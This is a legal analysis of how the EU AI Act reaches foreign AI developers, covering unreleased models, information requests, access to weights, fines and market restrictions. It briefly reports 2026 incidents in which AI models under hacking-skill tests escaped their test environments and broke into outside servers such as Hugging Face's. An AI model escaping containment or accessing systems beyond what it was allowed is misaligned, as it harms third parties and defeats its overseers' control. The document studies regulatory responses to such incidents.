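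The Commission's guidelines partly support the argument, since their examples of placing a model on the market include one "used for internal processes". Under Recital 97, however, the duties do not apply if the company uses its model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that tidies up the minutes of staff meetings would be exempt, but one that writes most of the code for a product sold in the EU probably would not be. Nobody has decided how close to the product a process must be to count as essential.

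A developer could object that Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting into service only for AI systems, and mentions only placing on the market for models. Recital 97 links the two, but a recital cannot override an article. The copyright duty has the same weakness. Pistillo also considers reading "placing on the market" itself to include a company's use of a model in its own business, which would avoid relying on the recital. But this would erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, and Pistillo finds the argument from recital 97 more persuasive.

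For a foreign developer, the words "in the Union" are probably more important than either point. Suppose a company in San Francisco builds a coding agent on an unreleased model. If its engineers in Dublin use the agent, the company has put a system into service in the EU, and recital 97 can apply to the model. Limiting the agent to the American offices would not put it into service in the EU, so a company that wanted to avoid the Act could easily block the Dublin office's access without slowing down most of its research.

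The company might still send the agent's results to Dublin. Pistillo suggests that Article 2(1)(c), the rule on foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, could apply when a developer's European staff use research results that an internal system produced abroad. That might create duties for the system, but not obviously for the model, because recital 97 requires the developer to have made the system available or put it into service. This route therefore leaves out the duties the AI Office would most want to enforce, evaluating systemic risk and reporting incidents, because they belong to the rules on models.

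None of this fits the incidents of 2026 very well. A developer testing a model's hacking skills has not supplied a system for use in its business, and Pistillo accepts that Article 2(8) exempts at least some testing before internal deployment. The Commission could use recital 97 if the company had already given the same model to its European staff for ordinary work. Otherwise, the Commission needs a different argument.

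### A loss of control that affects the EU market

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that the EU can enforce the law against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if it experiences a loss of control that affects the internal market. He counted cyberattacks and biological or chemical misuse among such cases. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico was more cautious, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example.

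These statements are hard to reconcile with the one about a model's whole life. If the duties apply from the start of pre-training, the Commission can enforce them before a model escapes. If they don't apply during testing, the Commission has to explain why an escape would make them apply. Article 2 does not mention loss of control or effects on the market.

One possible explanation is that Article 2(8) exempts testing, and a model that is breaking into another company's servers is no longer being tested. That is a reasonable reading of the exemption, but losing the exemption doesn't by itself bring a model within the Act. The developer must still have placed the model on the market, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face. Similarly, a carmaker hasn't sold a prototype that leaves the test track and hits a neighbour's wall, though it may be liable for the damage.

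Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, made a similar point to Soares. He described the Act as "product legislation" built around placing products on the market and putting them into service, and said there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) likewise places the Act among laws that regulate the safety of AI as a product. Gori also compared the Act with the EU's Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asked whether it should be enough for an AI company to say that it didn't want to lose control of a model, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent that. His comparison offers a good reason to regulate tests, but it does not show that the Act already does so.

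Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, seems to accept the narrower reading. He and three other members of the Parliament warned of "legislative gaps" and argued that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. The Commission denies this. When Benifei told Soares that the AI Office could obtain access to models, run its own evaluations and order recalls, he described the recalls as applying to dangerous models "placed on the EU market". A negotiator's later remarks carry little legal weight, but his reading is notable because he wants stronger enforcement and so has good reason to interpret the AI Office's powers broadly.

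The Commission's theory also has a practical weakness. A developer can prevent an escape only by taking precautions before the test. If the Act starts to apply when the model escapes, the Commission would be penalising the developer for not taking precautions that the Act did not yet require. It could avoid this by arguing that the duties had applied all along, but it would need one of the other two arguments to show that.

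### The effects doctrine in three competition cases

The idea that foreign conduct can fall under EU law because it affects the EU market has a history in competition law. The effects doctrine holds that a state may regulate conduct abroad that has sufficient effects on its territory. American courts applied it to foreign cartels from the 1940s. The EU's courts accepted it later, in three steps.

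*Wood Pulp* (1988) concerned producers from Finland, the United States, Canada and elsewhere, which the Commission had fined for coordinating the prices they charged customers in the European Community. The producers argued that the Community had no jurisdiction over them because they were based outside it. The Court of Justice held that the decisive factor was where a price agreement was implemented, not where it was made. The producers had implemented theirs in the Community by selling there at the coordinated prices, whether or not they used local subsidiaries or agents. The Court therefore relied on conduct within the Community and did not decide whether effects there would have been enough on their own.

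In *Gencor* (1999), a South African mining company and the British company Lonrho wanted to combine their platinum businesses in South Africa. The South African competition authority did not object, but the Commission prohibited the merger. The Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, upheld the prohibition. It held that international law allows the EU to apply its merger rules if a merger will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the European Community. The merger met this test because it would have left two companies dominating the world platinum market, including sales to European customers.

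*Intel* (2017) concerned rebates and payments with which the American chipmaker had, according to the Commission, tried to exclude its competitor AMD. Some of the conduct involved Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, and chips for delivery in China. Intel argued that the Commission had no jurisdiction over that part. The Court of Justice disagreed and confirmed that the test from *Gencor*, now called the qualified effects test, is an alternative to the implementation test from *Wood Pulp*. It also made the test easier to meet. The Commission may consider a company's strategy as a whole instead of judging each agreement separately, and the effects need only be probable. (The Court sent the case back to the lower court on other grounds.)

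The Hugging Face incident might not pass even this easier version. The model's escape was probably foreseeable, because developers isolate tests of hacking skills to prevent such escapes. The effect on Hugging Face was immediate, but if the servers were in the United States, any effect on the EU came indirectly, through the company's European business and users. It is even more doubtful that the effect was substantial, since other customers' models and datasets were not affected, according to Hardwareluxx. The RubyGems incident looks like a weaker case still, unless the models did more there than the public accounts suggest.

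### Whether the reasoning carries over to the AI Act

Competition law and the AI Act define their scope differently. The EU treaties prohibit agreements that restrict competition within the internal market. A foreign cartel that has this effect therefore falls within the wording, and a court only has to ask whether international law permits the EU to apply the prohibition. The AI Act's rule for models depends on a company placing a model on the market, so a harmful effect in the EU is not enough to make it apply.

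*Gencor* is the closest of the three cases, because the merger rules also define their own scope. They apply to companies whose worldwide and European turnover exceeds certain amounts. The court first confirmed that the merger met those thresholds, then asked whether applying the rules was compatible with international law. The effects test was therefore an additional condition for applying the statute. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the Commission could have prohibited a merger below the thresholds because its effects were large. If a court took the same approach to the AI Act, it would first ask whether the developer had placed the model on the EU market, and the case would end if the developer had not.

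The structure of Article 2 supports the same conclusion. The legislature covered foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, a rule that resembles an effects test. It did not extend that rule to models, and a court would hesitate to do so.

The Commission could still appeal to the Act's purpose, which includes protecting health, safety and fundamental rights from AI. The three cases would also help it answer the objection that regulating a test in California breaks international law. But EU law requires a clear legal basis for penalties. A developer facing a fine would say it had relied on Article 2(8), which exempts testing before release. That defence would be strong if the Commission's only answer was a doctrine from competition law.

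The doctrine would be more useful to the legislature. The three cases suggest that EU courts would accept an amendment to Article 2 covering unreleased models whose escape causes serious harm in the EU, at least where the harm was foreseeable, immediate and substantial.

### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has not yet had to defend its reading in court, because so far it has only requested information. In August 2026 it sent its first round of requests to more than 30 providers, asking how they protect their models from security threats, let outsiders test them and monitor them after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests to the scientific panel on 9 October. She said one subject was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under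 human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Constantin relays these details from the Euronews report and has not independently verified them.

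In the latest known step, the AI Office sent both companies further questions on 6 November, this time about the incidents themselves. Virkkunen told ECO that the office wanted to know how many there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. She confirmed that the companies had reported incidents, but said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

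This is an investigation only in a loose sense, although several press reports call it one. An information request asks a company for documents or answers, and the Commission can send one without accusing anyone of a breach. It can make a simple request or adopt a formal decision requiring the information, and Hardwareluxx reported in October that it was not publicly known which form the letters took. Before the Commission can impose a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. There is no sign that it has sent any here. Virkkunen told ECO that information requests always come first and that investigations could follow.

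The requests also don't show that the Act covers unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU that the Act clearly covers, so the Commission has good grounds to ask about their safety practices anyway. A company can answer questions about a test without conceding that the Act applied to that test.

The complaint about RubyGems depends on the Act having applied, since OpenAI could not otherwise have been obliged to report the incident. Even if it did apply, OpenAI could also argue that the incident was not serious as the Act defines it. The definition requires a result such as death, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and an unplanned interaction with a software repository may not have caused one. The Code of Practice could help the Commission, because OpenAI signed it and signatories have committed to report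 cyber incidents as well. But the Code is voluntary, and breaking it is not automatically a breach of the Act.

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents all took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The duties already applied to models released after August 2025, but both companies could also object to being fined for something they did before the law provided for fines. The Commission could more easily impose a fine for a failure that continued after 2 August 2026, such as a report that a company still had not submitted.

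The answers to the November questions may therefore determine which argument the Commission can use. If the research model in the Hugging Face incident came from the same pre-training run as a model on sale in the EU, the Commission can rely on its guidelines and does not need the effects doctrine. If OpenAI trained it separately and ran it only in the United States, the Commission would have to persuade the Court of Justice that a developer can place a model on the EU market by losing control of it.

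## Authorised representatives, information requests and access to models

OpenAI and Anthropic, like most developers the Act covers, keep most of their engineers, records and servers outside the EU, where Commission officials cannot inspect anything without permission. The Act therefore makes a foreign provider appoint someone in the EU to hold its documents and answer the authorities. It also lets the Commission demand information and access to the model, even when the records and the model are outside the EU.

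### The authorised representative

Article 54 of the Act requires a provider established outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before it places a model on the market. The representative must give the AI Office a copy of the mandate on request. The representative can be a law firm or a specialist company. The article does not rule out the provider's own subsidiary, so an American developer with one in Dublin may not need to hire an outside representative.

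The mandate must empower the representative to:

- check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties under Articles 53 and 55;
- keep a copy of the documentation for the authorities for ten years after the model enters the market, along with the provider's contact details;
- give the AI Office, on a reasoned request, all the information it needs to establish compliance;
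- cooperate with the AI Office and national authorities in any action on the model, including when another company has built it into an AI system.

The AI Office may contact the representative instead of the provider. Some governments object when foreign authorities deliver official documents on their territory, and the Commission can avoid this by writing to the representative's address in the EU. But the representative holds only paperwork, not the model's weights.

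The authorised representative's hardest task is checking the provider's compliance. To judge whether the provider has mitigated systemic risks, the representative would need the test results, the incident records and someone able to interpret them. Article 54 requires the provider to enable its representative to carry out its tasks, but an outside firm will probably check mainly that the required documents exist.

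If the representative considers, or has reason to consider, that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. Read literally, this duty applies to any breach, even publishing the training data summary late. I don't expect representatives to do this often, because an outside firm would lose a client and a subsidiary is unlikely to report its parent.

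When a representative ends the mandate, the AI Office receives a useful warning but loses its contact in the EU when it has the most questions. The Office can still write to the provider directly, and the provider must appoint a new representative or it will also breach Article 54.

### Models with public weights

A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the model's weights and information about its design and use, normally needs no representative. This exemption, like the one from documentation duties, does not cover models with systemic risk because, under Recital 104, openness is not a sufficient reason to excuse their providers from their duties.

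The authorities can learn a good deal about how a model is built from its published weights, but not which dangerous capabilities the developer tested for, what it found, or which incidents it has heard about since. The developer also can't recall the weights once people have copied them, so the AI Office needs someone who will answer quickly.

DeepSeek-V3, for example, is below the compute threshold and would need no representative if its licence qualified as free and open-source. If the Commission designated the model, DeepSeek would have to appoint one. Article 54 requires the appointment before the model enters the market, but the model would already be on the market by then, and the article sets no later deadline for this case.

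### Whether the Commission can fine the representative

Probably nobody can fine a model provider's authorised representative for neglecting its tasks under Article 54. Article 101, which gives the Commission its power to impose fines over general-purpose models, mentions only providers. Article 99 lets national authorities fine representatives for high-risk AI systems who neglect their duties, but it does not list Article 54. Member states probably cannot fill the gap with their own penalties, because Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the chapter on models.

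The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also requires many foreign companies to appoint a representative. Under one of its recitals, representatives should be subject to enforcement proceedings if the company breaks the law. In *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK* (2021), a man sued the British representative of an American company that had profiled him in a customer-screening database. The High Court in London struck out the claim. It held that the representative had some duties of its own, such as cooperating with the regulator, but was not liable for the company's breaches. The court also held that the recital could not create a liability missing from the articles. The judgment doesn't bind EU courts, but the same reasoning would protect a representative under the AI Act.

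By contrast, Article 13 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, expressly allows authorities to hold a foreign platform's legal representative liable for breaches of the law. The EU legislature had therefore written such a rule two years before it adopted the AI Act, which makes it hard to read one into Article 54. Liability would have given the Commission someone in the EU to penalise, but it would also have made representatives more expensive and harder to find.

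A provider can be penalised for not appointing a representative, as a Dutch case under the GDPR illustrates. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €525,000 against Locatefamily.com, a website run from outside the EU that published people's addresses and telephone numbers, for having no EU representative. It also threatened further penalties of €20,000 for every two weeks of delay, up to €120,000. The authority did not have to prove any other breach. Collecting the money is harder, because a company with no representative may also have no office or bank account in the EU.

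### Requests for information

Under Article 91, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation it has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, or for anything else necessary to assess its compliance. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its own work.

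According to Mondaq, an information request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Either the provider or its representative must reply. Lawyers may answer on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they submit.

Providers can probably refuse to incriminate themselves. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may require a company to provide facts and existing documents, but not to give answers that amount to admitting a breach. If the Court applied the same rule to the AI Act, the Commission could ask OpenAI when a model left its test environment and demand the logs, but could not make the company admit that its precautions were inadequate.

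The August 2026 letters seem to have been binding, although their title, according to Mätzler, was "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if its reply is misleading. Only a formal decision obliges it to answer. Mondaq describes the same two forms in the AI Act's rules on AI *systems*, but for models Article 91 has just one kind of request, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply with it. Pisonero Hernández also reports, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, that Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that requests would become mandatory in August.

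### When the Commission may evaluate a model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model after consulting the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. It can do this to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also test a model already classified as posing systemic risk to investigate those risks, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

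The second ground does little to help the Commission identify strong models below the compute threshold. Suppose the Commission suspects that a closed model trained on 5 × 10^24 operations matches the best models. It cannot evaluate the model as one with systemic risk, because nobody has classified it yet. It would have to ask the provider for its evidence, find the answer insufficient, and then order an evaluation to check whether the provider should have notified the Commission about it. This route is slow and works only if the model is on the EU market.

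### Access through an API, source code or weights

Article 92 lets the Commission request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

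The Commission orders access by a formal decision, which must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so a provider cannot comply with a connection too slow to run thousands of tests. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, but a challenge does not automatically suspend it.

The regulation lists several kinds of access, which allow quite different tests:

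- Through an API, evaluators see how the model answers. If its safeguards block a request for help with a cyberattack, they learn little about whether the model could have helped.
- With the weights, they can train the model to stop refusing and then measure what it is able to do. They can also study its internal computations.
- Source code can show how the provider trains the model and filters its answers.
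- With access to the hosting infrastructure, they can check how well the provider protects the model.

The Commission may demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and more. If engineers use a version without safeguards, the evaluators can ask for it. But the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could hardly demand the model's weights to check a copyright policy.

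A provider might object that Article 92 mentions source code but not weights or servers, and that an implementing regulation cannot extend the law it implements. For weights, this objection looks weak because the list in Article 92 is open-ended and some tests of dangerous capabilities are hard to do without access to the weights. The objection is stronger for hosting infrastructure, because Article 92 provides for evaluating a model, not for inspecting a data centre.

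The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, because the provider could use them to read the test questions and train the model to answer them well. But providers also use logs to detect theft of the model, which Article 55 requires them to guard against. The regulation allows the measure only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, so it permits a compromise, such as having an independent third party keep the logs.

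The regulation does not require the weights to leave the provider's servers. Evaluators in Brussels could work over a secure connection to a machine in Virginia. That would reduce the risk of theft and spare the Commission from running a very large model itself. The provider would have to make sure its security rules did not "materially impede" the evaluation.

### Independent experts and confidentiality

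The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. It may find them through an open call, a standing list or a public tender, or take them directly from the scientific panel. To judge their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months.

These contracts count against an expert but do not automatically exclude one. A strict ban would be difficult to apply, because people usually learn to test frontier models by working for the developers or under contract to them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on the subject. A provider may submit reasoned objections to an expert but has no veto.

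Experts must promise to keep what they see confidential, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them. If the case leads to proceedings for a fine, the provider can see the Commission's file, which may contain other companies' secrets. In principle, only named lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the provider may read the unredacted documents.

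These rules protect a developer against careless disclosure, but they can't guarantee that an expert's computer will withstand an attack by a foreign intelligence service. A developer worried about this has a reasonable case for keeping the weights on its own machines, though not for refusing access altogether.

### If the provider refuses

Suppose a provider in San Francisco offers evaluators access through an API but refuses to share the model's weights or let them speak to its engineers. The Commission cannot send officials to California to seize the weights or question the engineers. It can fine the provider for refusing access to the model and ultimately restrict the model in the EU, but neither step gives the evaluators the missing information.

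The Commission's power to question staff is weaker than press reports suggest. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview companies' employees during investigations, but Articles 91 and 92 do not mention interviews. Mondaq attributes the power to Article 75a, which lets the AI Office inspect premises and interview people when it investigates AI *systems* under its supervision. These include systems that a company builds on its own model, so officials might visit a developer's Dublin office to ask about its chatbot. They would still need the company's consent to question its engineers in San Francisco, and they probably could not use a chatbot inspection to investigate how the company tested the underlying model.

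A provider is unlikely to be able to refuse an information request merely because its records are abroad. In 2024 the Commission searched the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies. It demanded employees' emails, some of which were on servers in China. Nuctech asked the General Court to suspend the demand, arguing in part that complying would break Chinese law. The court's president refused, reasoning that the Commission must be able to obtain information held outside the EU when it investigates conduct that affects the EU market. The ruling was only interim, however, and Nuctech had EU subsidiaries that the Commission could search, whereas for AI models the Commission has to rely on the provider to send the material.

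Temu, a Chinese-founded shopping platform, is a more recent example under the same foreign-subsidies rules. According to the law firm Sorainen (2026), the Commission's preliminary view is that Temu failed to comply with several requests about its EU activities, IT systems and business records, and may have obstructed the investigation. These rules also let the Commission decide a case on the facts available if a company does not cooperate. The AI Act contains no such rule for models, so the Commission would have to prove a breach with other evidence.

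Some of that evidence could come from insiders. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the AI Office has set up a confidential channel for people who work with model providers and another for companies that build on the models. An engineer in California could use the first, but EU whistleblower law would do little to protect her job.

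A refusal hinders the Commission less if the developer has published the model's weights, because the AI Office then lacks only the developer's records and access to its staff. Failing to respond can also hurt a provider that wants to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, because the provider bears the burden of proof.

### The requests of August 2026

So far the Commission has used only the first of these powers. Its FAQ on the new powers says the AI Office prefers to start with technical dialogue with providers, and these talks had gone on for a year before the first formal requests.

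Mätzler dates the letters to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but the Commission must have sent them earlier, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August. 29 August was a Saturday, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) mentions a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen from that weekend, which may explain Mondaq's date.

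The letters to one group of companies contained questions about safety and security. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), these included how a company prevents people or other AI systems from stealing its model, and what it does with outside evaluators' recommendations. The other group had to explain how they comply with EU copyright law and provide summaries of their training data. According to Mondaq, these companies had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in the AI Office's informal talks.

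Mondaq and Nemko Digital both report that the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright alone, but the Commission's own figure covers the copyright and safety groups together. Its spokesman, Regnier, said it had written to more than 30 companies in two main areas, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen later gave a breakdown of about 10 companies for safety and about 20 for copyright, which roughly matches Regnier's total.

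The Commission did not publish the names of the recipients, which were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen confirmed in October that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She did not say which letter the Chinese companies received. A safety letter would suggest that the AI Office believes a Chinese model poses systemic risk, but a copyright letter would not, because every provider of a general-purpose model has copyright duties. Nemko Digital reports that the Commission did not write to some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. The lack of a letter therefore proves little about a company.

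In November Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had replied and that the AI Office was analysing the answers. She mentioned no refusals, but did not say whether every company had answered fully or how the Chinese companies had responded. There is no public sign that the Commission has since ordered access to a model.

### The AI Office's staff

Virkkunen told the Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff before enforcement began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan's July figure of 36 was for the unit that evaluates models, which may be the same unit counted at a different time or in a different way.

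McNeil reported in late July that the office was adding 38 people. Forkast reported that it was recruiting about 40 contract staff, including technologists and lawyers, with applications due by 8 September. These may well be the same posts, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

The unit has about 40 people for the roughly 10 companies in the safety group, or about four per company, and they also handle notifications, safety reports and incidents. The think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The whole office employed about that many people in 2026. Until it grows, the AI Office could probably run only a few full evaluations at once and would need outside experts for much of the work.

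## Fines and market restrictions against companies abroad

The Commission can fine a foreign developer that breaks the rules or refuses to cooperate, and can restrict its model on the EU market. There is no public sign that the Commission had done either by 4 December 2026. According to Uuk, an open letter in November urged EU leaders to ensure that evaluations, market removal and fines follow the information requests, which suggests that none of these had happened yet. The signatories included three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

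### The four grounds for a fine

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, such as withdrawing a model;
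- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The Commission can therefore fine a provider for not cooperating, without proving that its model is dangerous. This is useful against companies abroad because the Commission has evidence in its own files if a developer in California ignores a letter, whereas most of the evidence that the developer neglected its safety tests is in California.

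The Act does not define negligence, and EU courts interpret it strictly in competition law. In *Schenker* (2013), Austrian freight companies had coordinated their prices after a law firm advised them that the arrangement was lawful. The Court of Justice held that a company cannot escape a fine on the ground that its lawyer gave it wrong advice. If the Court took the same approach here, an American developer could not avoid a fine by relying on a legal opinion that its internal models were outside the Act. A provider that had followed the Commission's own guidelines would have a much better defence, because the Commission would be penalising conduct it had described as acceptable.

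### The ceiling of 3% or €15 million

A fine may not exceed 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) gives these figures correctly, but some press reports give 7%. Article 99, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, sets that higher ceiling (7% or €35 million) for prohibited AI practices. One such practice is offering AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which has been banned since 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A company that develops a model and also sells a prohibited product built on it could face the 7% ceiling for the product, but not for failing to assess the model's systemic risks.

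The two limits for model providers meet at a turnover of €500 million:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

Above that turnover, the percentage sets the maximum fine. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025 in its annual accounts. If all of that revenue counts, the Commission could fine Google up to about $12 billion in 2026.

The calculation is harder for a private American laboratory, because press reports usually give its "run rate", the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Suppose a laboratory's monthly revenue rose steadily from $1 billion in January to $3 billion in December. Its run rate in December would be $36 billion, but its revenue for the year would be only $24 billion. The ceiling for a fine in the following year would be $720 million, not the $1.08 billion calculated from the run rate. For a company growing this fast, the ceiling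 also rises with each year the Commission takes to decide.

DeepSeek, a smaller Chinese laboratory, estimated in early 2025 that its models would bring in $562,027 a day if it charged full price for all use, but said its actual revenue was substantially lower. The theoretical amount is about $205 million a year, and 3% of that is about $6 million. On those old figures, the fixed limit of €15 million would apply to DeepSeek, as it would to any provider with a turnover below €500 million.

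For a small company with an annual turnover of €50 million, the fixed limit of €15 million is 30% of a year's sales. Article 99 caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of its two limits, but Article 101 has no such rule. The Commission must still keep the fine proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, so a small provider would be unlikely to receive the maximum for submitting a document late.

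The Commission's power to charge a provider for each day of delay is doubtful. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting the amount, but it empowers the Commission only to impose fines. EU competition law expressly allows both. Without daily penalties, a provider that keeps refusing access to a model knows the most it can be fined, at least until the Commission starts another case.

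### Whose turnover counts in a corporate group

Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers" and does not mention their parent companies. This could make a large difference to fines when a big group develops its models in a subsidiary. If Alibaba's cloud business were the provider of its models, for instance, the group's much larger income from online shopping might not count.

In competition law, the whole group's turnover usually counts, because the rules apply to an "undertaking", meaning an economic unit that can include several companies. In *ILVA* (2025), the Court of Justice applied this meaning to the GDPR and held that the maximum fine depends on the undertaking's turnover. The GDPR uses the word in its rules on fines, and one of its recitals refers to the competition-law meaning. Article 99 of the AI Act also uses the word, but Article 101 does not, and the Act defines a provider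 as a natural or legal person or a public body, which suggests a single company.

The Commission could answer that Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". If only the subsidiary's turnover counted, a group could lower the maximum fine by putting its models in a subsidiary with few sales. This is a good policy argument, but a company challenging a fine could reply that the legislature referred to undertakings elsewhere and did not do so here.

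In some cases, the Commission may have a simpler way to use a parent company's turnover. If the parent paid its subsidiary to develop a model and sold it under the parent's brand, the parent would itself fit the Act's definition of a provider. This would not work for an investor that merely owns a laboratory. DeepSeek's models carry DeepSeek's name, so the income of High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that funded it, would probably not count.

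### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request measures from a provider "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the authorised representative. It may ask the provider to mitigate a systemic risk in the EU if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. It may also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it.

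A provider that refuses a request for these measures can be fined. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to mitigate the risk during the dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. It can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, if the measures do not work, or if the systemic risk changes significantly.

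The first item in the list of measures oddly omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk. To require safety improvements, the Commission apparently has to evaluate the model first and then request mitigation. It does not need an evaluation to fine a provider for breaching Article 55, and the power to restrict a model does not expressly require one either. But removing a model from the market would be a severe response to inadequate testing if the Commission could have ordered the tests instead.

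Article 93 does not let the Commission order a company abroad to stop training a model. The closest power it grants is to request risk mitigation. The Commission might argue that pausing training would mitigate a risk arising from the model's development, and might make the pause a condition of staying on the EU market. The developer could refuse, withdraw the model from the EU market and continue training outside the EU.

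### Interim measures

The Commission can also act before it has completed a case. Under Article 5 of its implementing regulation of July 2026, it may order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

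A provider could challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures because the AI Act itself does not mention them. Article 101 allows the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings about fines, but keeping a product off the market goes beyond procedure. The Commission could rely on *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice accepted interim measures in competition cases even though the legislation at the time did not mention them. The Court reasoned that the Commission needed them to make its final decisions effective. The same reasoning could apply to the power to restrict a model under Article 93.

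Even if the power is valid, the Commission may be unable to fine a provider only for ignoring an interim order. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with measures requested under Article 93, but interim orders come from a different regulation. The Commission could avoid this problem by making an Article 93 request at the same time.

### Recalling an API and recalling weights

A developer that offers its model through an API can comply with a restriction within hours. It can refuse requests from accounts in the EU and stop other companies from reselling access there. Some users will get around the block, but the developer still runs the model and can close their accounts when it finds them.

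Restricting a foreign model's access to the EU market is effective, but it can also harm European companies that rely on the model. Suppose a company in Lyon has built its only product on an American model. If the Commission restricts the model, the product stops working, although the company has done nothing wrong. The Commission therefore has a reason to try mitigation first, and to give European customers time to switch if the risk allows it.

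A market restriction has much less effect if the developer has published the model's weights. The developer can remove them from its page on a public repository, which stops some new downloads, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers. Anyone who has a copy can upload it elsewhere or use it to make a new version. Many open licences also give users a permanent right to keep the model.

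The Commission cannot use Article 93 to deal with those copies, because the article allows requests only to providers. A student in Prague who has downloaded the weights is not a provider, and under the Commission's guidelines, neither is the company that hosts the repository. National authorities could still act against AI systems built on the model, but they would have to find those systems one at a time.

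For a model with public weights, the Commission therefore needs to act before the release. An interim order could in principle keep the weights off the EU market, but only if the Commission learned of the danger in time and could show a likely breach. The developer might argue that it was not yet a provider because it had not placed the model on the market. That argument would be weaker if the developer had already notified the Commission of the model and planned to release it in the EU.

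### The provider's right to respond

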